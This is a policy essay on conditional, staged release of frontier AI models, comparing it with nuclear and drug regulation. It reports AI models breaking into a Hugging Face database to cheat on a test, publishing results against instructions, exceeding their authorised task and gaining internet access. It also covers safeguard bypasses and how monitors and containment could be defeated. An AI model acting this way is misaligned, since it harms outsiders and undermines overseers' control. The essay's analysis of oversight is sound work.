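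The opponents had a point. In August Yin disagreed with how his colleagues had resolved some of the pipe-support questions, but the commissioners gave more weight to the panel and the outside committee. In a statement attached to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, one commissioner objected that a proper check of Yin's concerns would take only a few weeks. A divided court put the full-power order on hold on 17 August and lifted its injunction on 31 October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel gets leeway to issue full license to Diablo Canyon* (1984). A regulator can resist this momentum by writing down, before it allows a step, which results would make it reverse that step.

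### What to know at each stage of access

An AI developer can also widen access in steps. A model usually starts in isolated testing, then goes to the company's staff, then selected partners, then the public. Some developers also let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

| Stage | What the regulator should know first | What the developer can undo | What it can't undo |
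|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | Testers have tried to get out of the environment and failed | Any run, by stopping it | Damage to outsiders if the isolation fails |
| Staff use | How the model behaves with the tools and permissions staff will give it, and whether monitoring catches misbehaviour | Staff access, and the model's work if staff have labelled it | Leaks, and unlabelled work that others have built on |
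| Vetted partners | What one skilled customer could do with the model, and who each user is | Each partner's access | What partners have already learned or copied |
| General access | Valid results for every serious risk, and for the final safeguards | Everyone's access | Harm already done, and answers users have kept |
| Downloadable weights | Valid results for every serious risk with the safeguards removed | Nothing once people have copies | Every copy |

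Developers can end general access quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut off two models for all customers. But nobody can recall published weights, and people who have them can train the safeguards away. So if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, no restriction can stand in for a missing test.

The stages are useful only if the tests cover what users can do at each stage. Staff may run a model as a team of agents when the testers ran only one copy. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, warns that testing agents one at a time does not always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome (quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). If the testers ran only single agents, the regulator should limit early users to single agents too.

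The EU code already provides for some checks between stages. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during a model's life. The chapter suggests user access as one basis for these points, so a regulator could ask a signatory to set one when staff start using the model.

For rare and severe harms, the regulator should first ask for limits on what the model can do. Taking away a model's tools, or having it refuse a whole subject, can reduce the worst harm it could cause, just as running Diablo Canyon at 5% power made the worst possible accident smaller. Limiting the number of users makes misuse less likely but does not change the worst thing a single user could do.

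### Safeguards for a danger that tests cannot exclude

If tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can apply the safeguards that ability would require. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model could give people with basic technical knowledge significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included software that screened questions and answers for weapons content, and limits on how fast data could leave the computers holding the model. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might relax the protections if further testing showed the model did not need them.

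OpenAI made a similar decision about its unreleased Astra model in August 2026. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities, the level that requires the strictest security under its rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then applied those rules to all work with Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. A significant number of training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Since at least December 2025, OpenAI had been planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

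This approach is practical for a regulator, who doesn't have to settle whether the ability exists. The developer pays for expensive safeguards while that question is open, so it has a reason to finish the tests, since a good result might let it drop them.

Precautionary safeguards protect only against the danger they were designed for. Anthropic's weapons filters would not stop a model from interfering with the software that monitors it. A regulator should therefore match each missing test to a safeguard and treat any missing test without one as an unprotected risk.

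The safeguards also have to work. British government testers found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. A Westword article by a computer scientist who works on malware cites 2025 research showing that any filter added to an existing model is unreliable. Filters still stop less capable or less persistent users, but the regulator should not rely on a filter alone when a single bypass could cause the harm. It should count a filter only after red-teamers have attacked the version that will ship.

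The speed of a restriction matters too. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A run could therefore continue for an hour after the system detects a concern. In one of Anthropic's break-ins, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a malicious package within about an hour. An alarm that slow can limit a long attack, but it cannot replace a test of whether the model will start one.

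### Limited and withheld releases in 2026

Three developers publicly held back models in 2026, but not all of them were waiting for test results. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because, in tests, the model had discovered thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers that a criminal or hostile state could have used to break into computers around the world. Anthropic gave access to only about 50 companies and organisations so that they could fix the vulnerabilities first. When it wanted to add more, the White House objected, according to Westword.

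On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and restricted access to it (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026).

Two days earlier OpenAI had announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the model was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain of OpenAI described a trade-off between avoiding "laziness" and staying within scope. If that trade-off exists, fixing one problem could worsen the other, so a developer should repeat the tests for both.

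| Model | What the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out a dangerous ability | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| Astra, August 2026 | Early evidence of a possible dangerous ability | Tightened security and paused some work |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Tests had confirmed a dangerous ability | Gave about 50 organisations access |
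| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google had safety concerns | Kept it from the public for the time being |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model had fallen short of the company's standard | Did not release it |

While a test is unfinished, a restriction has to protect people against any result the test might reasonably produce, and it can end if the result is good. If the model has already failed the test, the developer has to change the model or its safeguards and test again before the restriction can end. In the case of Mythos Preview, however, more testing would not have made wider access safe, because that depended on how quickly other companies repaired their software.

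Developers do not always make the difference clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes such decisions, including the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, to needing extra time to reach the company's own safety standards. A regulator given this explanation should ask whether the developer needs the time to finish testing or to retrain the model. Retraining may require repeating tests that the model has already passed. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, pointed out after OpenAI's decision that retraining can also improve the score without fixing the problem. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond the tests that had exposed the fault.

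Barez and several other researchers welcomed the decision, but Barez argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. It was strict this time, but outsiders could not have overruled a more lenient decision.

### When staff use an unreleased model

Holding back a release does not protect anyone from what the model does while it runs inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a database at Hugging Face to cheat on a cyber test whose answers were hosted there. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the attack to a new aircraft crashing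 on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

A day before it announced the breach, OpenAI disclosed that a model its staff had been using had publicly posted its own test results, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and gave it back to staff. Transformer calculates that the public heard about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

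Internal use also creates risks that customer use does not. Staff often work with versions that have few or no safeguards, so a dishonest employee or an intruder could do more harm with them than with the public product. Models also now help build their successors. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A model that introduced subtle errors into that code, or into safety experiments, could do damage that nobody noticed for months.

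OpenAI slowed down twice after the breach. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. In November it described three stages for every model:

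1. In research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. Because they can't yet rely on its behaviour, they depend mainly on isolation and monitoring, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI monitors all such use that involves tools.
3. In external deployment, the model becomes available to outside people and organisations.

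A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though the order may come only after the half-hour steps for detecting and checking a problem.

These reviews resemble the steps at Diablo Canyon, except that the company is both applicant and regulator. Its internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should go further and that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It admits that full safety cases, which are comprehensive evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, are still an aspiration.

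### Whether to regulate internal use

The first reason to regulate testing before release is that it has already harmed outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a rule that began at release would not have protected it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

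Existing law does little about these risks. In California, a single AI adviser in the state's emergency office reviews the reports that large developers file on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether companies follow their own plans. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face breach would not have counted as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle how far EU law reaches.

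The best argument against regulation is that internal use is a kind of test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used these findings to write new evaluations. If a regulator had banned staff use until every planned test was complete, the model might have passed them all and then failed in the same ways after its public release.

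Delay can also hold up safety work. The August security rules caused significant costs and delays for OpenAI's research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of the stalled jobs were evaluations. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, but a regulator issuing a blanket order might not give that work priority. Critics of a slowdown also argue that restrictions on American research would let China overtake the United States.

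The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a rule that only required employees to get permission before using a model for their work would not have prevented it. A regulator concerned about such attacks has to start with the test environment.

These arguments count heavily against requiring all tests to be complete before internal use, but much less against requiring the developer to test its containment first. Testing containment takes less time than a full testing programme, protects outsiders and leaves researchers free to look for faults. A regulator could require evidence that the containment works before the first risky test. Before staff use, it could require working monitoring, a way to stop the model quickly, and test results for the tools staff will give it. The developer could then add other tools as it completes their tests.

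### The stages applied to Model M

On day 12, Model M's biological tests are complete. It also has 300 clean cyber results, provided the faulty off switch did not affect them. It has no valid results for loss of control or manipulation. The developer has asked for an early general release.

| Stage | Answer on day 12 | Reason or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | Continue | The developer repairs the off switch, and testers check that the environment is sealed |
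| Staff use | Up to 50 people, conversation only | The model gets no tools and no access to the company's code, monitoring software or test results |
| Vetted partners | Up to 20 companies, conversation only, once the developer has cleared the cyber results | Named users and a limit of a million requests in total |
| General access | No | Two risks have no valid results |
| Downloadable weights | No | The developer could not recall them |

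Without tools, Model M cannot switch off its monitoring software itself, so the restriction directly addresses the harm that the loss-of-control tests were meant to measure. The model might still persuade an employee to switch it off, so the developer should exclude the people who maintain the monitoring and those who write the safety report from the first group of users.

Limiting the number of requests reduces the number of possible failures. Suppose a general release would bring a billion requests, 1% of them risky, with the same mix of risks as before. At the overall upper limit of 10.75%, the ten million risky requests could produce up to 1,075,000 failures. A million requests from the partners, with the same mix, could produce up to 1,075. Loss of control accounts for 5% of the risky requests, so if those failures need tools, removing the tools eliminates 500 possible failures and leaves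 575. If all 200 manipulation tests were later completed without a failure, the maximum would fall to about 80.

Vetted partners would probably send fewer risky requests than the public, which would lower the limit further. But the regulator should not accept a weak result on biological weapons just because the total is low.

Both restrictions are easy to test. Engineers can log in as a partner and try to make Model M open a web page, run a program or send a message. They can also check that the system refuses further requests once a partner has used up its share. They should practise closing all 20 accounts at once. They should not use the simulated office network from the loss-of-control tests for these checks, because a restriction gives no protection if it has the same fault as the test it replaces.

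If Model M then fails its manipulation tests, the developer can close the accounts and knows which companies to warn. After a general release, the developer could close accounts just as quickly but would be unlikely to find everyone the model had misled.

Partners who need the tools have to wait for the loss-of-control results, because no restriction on the conversation-only version can show how Model M behaves when it can run programs. They may well be right if they complain that a model without tools is of little use to them, especially for programming.

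## Attach conditions and see that the testing is completed

Once Model M's partners have their accounts, its developer has less reason to finish the tests quickly, and the testers may have moved on to the next model. A restriction expected to last ten days can last a year, or gradually weaken as customers ask for more. Before the first account opens, the regulator should therefore settle how the missing tests will get done.

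### What a condition has to contain

Nobody could enforce a promise to "complete manipulation testing as soon as practicable". A workable condition has five parts:

- the missing test, with the version of the model and the number of runs, so that the developer can't substitute an easier one
- the acceptance criterion, fixed before the results arrive
- a date, or an event that may not happen until the test is done
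- the person who confirms the result, who should not report to whoever runs the launch
- what happens automatically if the developer misses the date, and what happens if the model fails

Automatic expiry matters most. Without it, the regulator has to make a new decision to end access while customers object and the developer asks for more time. If the permission expires on its own, the developer has to make the case for renewing it.

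A missed deadline and a failed test need different consequences. Regulators can restore access when late results arrive, but after a failed test the developer must first change the system and retest it.

The checklists in American reactor licences worked largely because a reactor was automatically barred from loading fuel until every item was complete. Conditions are harder to enforce on a product that people already use, as drug regulators have found.

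### Drugs on sale before the final trial

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given some drugs for serious diseases "accelerated approval". The company first shows an effect on an early measure, such as tumour growth, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It may then sell the drug, but it has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

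Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers these approvals from 1992 to 2025, except those for vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60% of cases and were still running trials in 26%. The other 14% had been withdrawn, mainly because the drug did not work (8% of all approvals), nobody had run the trial (3%) or the drug was unsafe (2%). Among approvals with a final outcome, roughly one in five were withdrawn.

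A drug can also be "confirmed" without being shown to help patients live longer or better. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a study of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed the growth of tumours. Of those that later won full approval, a third had not been shown to improve either survival or quality of life.

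According to HCPLive, a medical news site, 54 of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 missed their deadline. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted only trials overdue on a single day, and found 24 at the start of January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, and the worst was 59 months late. One of the 24 concerned a lung cancer drug for which some 35,000 Americans may be eligible. Dardouri and DiStefano measured from the original due date, as an AI regulator should, because otherwise a developer could avoid being late by moving the date.

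### Requiring the test to be under way

Congress responded to such delays in late 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

The FDA's non-binding draft *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes three tests for whether a trial is "underway". The trial must have a completion date consistent with diligent effort, the company's progress and plans must make that date credible, and the first patients must have enrolled. Companies should propose benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients and hospitals taking part by the approval date. If recruitment would be especially hard once the drug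 is on sale, the FDA may require every patient to be enrolled before approval.

The rule addresses the problem that patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, manufacturers mostly liked the rule because it helps them recruit patients.

The FDA allows exceptions, mainly for rare diseases. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for a disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only if the drug was approved. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025, and the company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in the trial.

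AI tests depend on testers and computers rather than on recruiting patients, and the developer may want those testers and computers for something else after launch. Before allowing provisional access, a regulator can ask for the first valid results, the names of the testers and proof that the computing time is reserved. Doing so would also reveal faults like Model M's disconnected off switch before anyone relied on the completion date.

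A delay in testing may itself be a warning sign. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that cancer drugs won regular approval sooner if their confirmatory trials were already under way at accelerated approval, and also if those trials showed a substantial benefit. The study looked back at past approvals, so it can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of a company being eager because it expects good results. Either way, a regulator should ask to see the results so far when a test is late.

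### Thirty-one open issues in a reactor design

British regulators set much tighter conditions for unfinished work on the EPR, a French reactor design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) began assessing the design in 2007 and was due to finish in mid-2011. By about halfway through, it was clear that some technical questions would have to wait, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011).

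ONR gave the design interim acceptance on 14 December 2011, valid for ten years. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 issues by name and reference number, including flooding inside the plant, the safety of the spent fuel pool, the control systems and the lessons of the Fukushima accident earlier that year. ONR said it did not intend to allow safety-related construction of the reactor buildings to start until the designers, EDF and Areva, had dealt with every issue.

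The designers had to submit a resolution plan for each issue. ONR sent plans back for changes until it was persuaded that the proposed work, methods and timetable would be enough to settle the issue, according to its *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012). It published the plans, and when delivery dates moved, it published the new schedules alongside the original ones.

To close an issue, ONR needed written confirmation of five things:

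1. The designers had submitted everything they had agreed to provide.
2. ONR had reviewed it.
3. The designers had answered all its technical questions.
4. They had identified every change the design needed.
5. The response was adequate.

A separate panel then challenged the conclusion and made the final decision. The first issue closed on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December, and final acceptance followed on 13 December. The year's work cost the regulator about £7.5 million, which the designers paid. The designers had made 82 changes to the design by the end of the whole assessment.

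Many issues closed late in the year. ONR's *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design* (2012) announced 12 closures at once, leaving one issue open. Parts of a complex project often finish at the same time, so this does not prove that anyone rushed. But outsiders could not easily check whether anyone had, because ONR published its closure letters first and did not expect to finish publishing its detailed reasons until March 2013.

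The stronger criticism concerns the issues left off the list of 31. ONR had a second category, "assessment findings", for matters important to safety but not critical to the decision to start building. Bateman's *Hinkley C* counts 724 of them and argues that the regulator created the category to keep to its schedule. It quotes John Large, a nuclear engineer, who thought that many of these findings concerned major parts of the design and that the assessment was therefore incomplete. ONR answered that it would have raised most of them later anyway, when a company applied to build at a particular site.

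Both descriptions fit the later record. EDF is building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C, and by March 2020 it had closed 284 of about 700 findings (ONR, *Outstanding GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C*, 2020). In September 2024, almost twelve years after final acceptance, 255 were still open (ONR, *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C*, 2024). EDF must close each one by a set milestone, such as loading fuel, though ONR had agreed to move a few milestones. ONR also warned against judging the design by the number of open findings, because they vary in importance and some need evidence that only start-up tests can provide.

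Deferring the findings was reasonable because an unbuilt reactor is harmless and each finding had to be closed before a specified step. Large's objection is still partly right, since a design change costs far more once the concrete is in place. An AI regulator can use the same two categories, but only for steps that it can still prevent. For example, it could require a test to be finished before the model gets tools. After a general release, there may be no later step to attach a test to.

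### Open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, told a conference years later that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

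*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the same passage, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers.

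According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". The people responsible nevertheless treated the job as done. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption turned the safety case into paperwork.

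The clearest warning sign was that seven in ten entries on the hazard list had no final answer. Anyone could have seen this by counting them, without knowing anything about fuel systems. Another sign was the use of past experience as evidence of safety. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recalls the review's point that, judged by past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could have seemed safe the day before their disasters. The independent adviser's involvement, the long schedule and the large bill may have made the work look more thorough than it was.

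A developer could repeat this mistake by marking four tests "ongoing" in a safety report and pointing out that last year's model caused no trouble. The regulator should require every test to be marked passed, failed or open, and should not accept the report as final while any test that the safety claim depends on is open. Changing a test's status from "open" to "further research" should need the same approval as changing the test itself.

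### Approvals that outlast a failed trial

Some drugs have also kept their provisional approvals after the promised evidence failed to appear or turned out to be bad. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe several such cases.

In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help, and in trials of Exondys 51 it had reached less than 1%. The manufacturer, Sarepta, did not produce data to confirm that the drug works by its deadline, but still sells it.

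Sarepta did complete a trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and children on a placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The FDA gave the treatment full approval for children who can walk and provisional approval for those who can't. Several patients then died of liver failure, and the agency abruptly told Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency let shipments resume for patients who can walk.

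The FDA had some reasons for leniency. Treated children did better on secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up, and families said this mattered to them. But the trial was not designed to support conclusions about those measures, so a regulator that accepts them is changing the acceptance criterion after seeing the results.

Withdrawal also becomes costly once people depend on a product. Patients have organised their treatment around it, and the company keeps earning money while it appeals. Manufacturers have formally contested withdrawal only three times:

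| Drug | Use | Months from proposal to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin | Breast cancer | 11 |
| Makena | Preventing premature birth | 30 |
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 7 |

The FDA used its new, faster powers only for Pepaxto.

Officials who withdraw an approval may also have to admit that they were wrong to grant it. It is hard to prove that reluctance to do so influenced any particular decision, and the FDA has become more willing to withdraw approvals. It withdrew six for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. Still, a regulator can make the admission easier by giving the decision on withdrawal to someone who took no part in the approval, much as ONR gave its panel the final decision. Automatic expiry also helps, because nobody has to overturn a colleague's decision.

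A regulator can avoid all these difficulties by granting full approval at the start, since the company then has no obligation to run a confirmatory trial and no deadline to miss, but the regulator loses the evidence the trial would have provided. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes researchers' criticism that the FDA has done this with cancer drugs, based on the same kind of early measures that accelerated approval relies on.

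### What early approval is worth

Defenders of provisional approval have a strong case in medicine. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. Merck believes that provisional approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Some of these patients would have died waiting for the final trial.

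The argument is weaker for AI because the wait is usually much shorter. The median time from accelerated to full approval is still nearly three years, whereas Model M's developer needs about ten more days. It is also weaker because, while a patient with advanced cancer can choose an uncertain drug over a worse alternative, someone whose computer a model attacks never agreed to the risk. Provisional access makes the most sense where delay itself causes serious harm, such as when defenders need a powerful model to repair their software before criminals have one like it.

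Early use can also produce evidence that no test before release would have produced. OpenAI learned of new kinds of failure from limited use by its staff, and some of the EPR's open findings can be resolved only in a working plant. This is a good reason to allow some early use if someone collects the evidence. A safety board can stop a confirmatory trial if too many patients are harmed, but no such board protects people who get the same drug from their own doctor. A condition for an AI model should therefore require the developer to record what happens to early users, and should name the events that would end their access immediately.

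Ordinary use can't replace the missing test. If 20 friendly companies use Model M for a week without complaint, the regulator learns little about what a skilled propagandist could do with it.

### When the next model arrives first

The quickest contested drug withdrawal took seven months. Outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra three months later, so a procedure that slow could end with an order against a model that most customers had already stopped using. The European Commission can fine developers, but by early December its inquiries into the break-ins disclosed in July had not led to formal proceedings. American testing bodies depend on developers' consent.

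The EU code's rules on updating a Model Report (Measure 7.6, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces) are of limited help in getting testing completed. A signatory must update the report on any of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the signatory will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

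Suppose a developer that has signed the code releases a model on 1 March 2027 with one test unfinished, which it described as extra research. If the model stays the same, no six-month update is due. If the developer adds tools in June, it has to update the report before customers get them. If the model changes only in small ways, an update is due on 1 September, but that requirement lapses once the developer plans to release a stronger model on 25 September. The code does not state what happens if that release is delayed.

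Under a more useful rule in Measure 7.6, a signatory must also update its report and repeat the full risk assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The code's first example is the occurrence of a condition that the developer itself had said would make its case fail. Other examples include a serious incident, a near miss and a better test method.

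The AI Office could ask the developer to include the missing test among those conditions: "Our justification no longer holds if we have not completed the 200 manipulation tests by 22 March, or if the model fails more than two of them." Missing the date would then trigger a new assessment under the code. The exemption for models that will soon be replaced would not apply, because it covers only the six-month updates. The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the new report, so the AI Office should agree a date for that too. The developer would also need to judge the restricted version's risks acceptable before releasing it.

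The condition has to bind the developer, so that replacing the model doesn't end the obligation to test. The developer may drop the old model's test if it ends all use of that model, but it then has to run the test on the new model before release. The AI Office should get some warning of a replacement, because a full Model Report has to describe the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. But someone at the office has to read those plans, and the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that its staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

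### Conditions for Model M

On day 12, the regulator is willing to let up to 20 companies use Model M for conversation only. It might write these conditions:

1. Before any partner gets an account, the developer must show that the faulty off switch did not affect the 300 cyber results, and must deliver at least 20 valid manipulation results.
2. By the end of day 22, the developer must deliver valid results for all 200 manipulation tests, run on the version whose digital fingerprint it has registered. Model M passes with two failures or fewer.
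3. By the same date, the developer must deliver the remaining 300 cyber results. Model M passes if it has completed no more than six attacks in all 600 tests.
4. Model M may not have tools until it has gone through all 400 loss-of-control tests, on the repaired set-up, without once trying to switch off its monitoring.
5. The testers must send their results to the regulator and the developer at the same time. An official who took no part in the day-12 decision confirms each pass or failure in writing.
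6. All partner accounts close at the end of day 24 unless that official has confirmed the passes under conditions 2 and 3. The developer may take longer, but the accounts stay closed until it has finished.
7. If Model M fails a test, or harms anyone outside the programme, the accounts close at once. A changed version has to repeat every test that the change could affect.
8. These conditions apply to any new version or successor that the developer offers the partners. Model M may not serve as a reference for lighter testing of another model until it has passed all the tests.
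9. The developer must tell each partner which tests are unfinished.

At its present pace, the developer would finish on day 22, and the official would then have two days to check the results. The loss-of-control condition needs no date, because the developer can't offer the tools until it has done the work. The last condition is modeled on the FDA's requirement that the label of a provisionally approved drug describe the uncertainty about its benefits.

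The regulator has to defend its choice of pass marks. Two failures in 200 independent tests would put the 95% upper limit on the manipulation failure rate at about 3.1%. The partners' million requests might include 500 risky ones of this kind, which would mean up to 16 failures at that rate. For cyberattacks, the regulator never accepted the developer's own limit of 20% and has replaced it with a pass mark of 1%.

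The partners would have their accounts for less than two weeks before the results arrived. Unless one of them urgently needs the model, the regulator could ask them to wait, which would make the nine conditions unnecessary.
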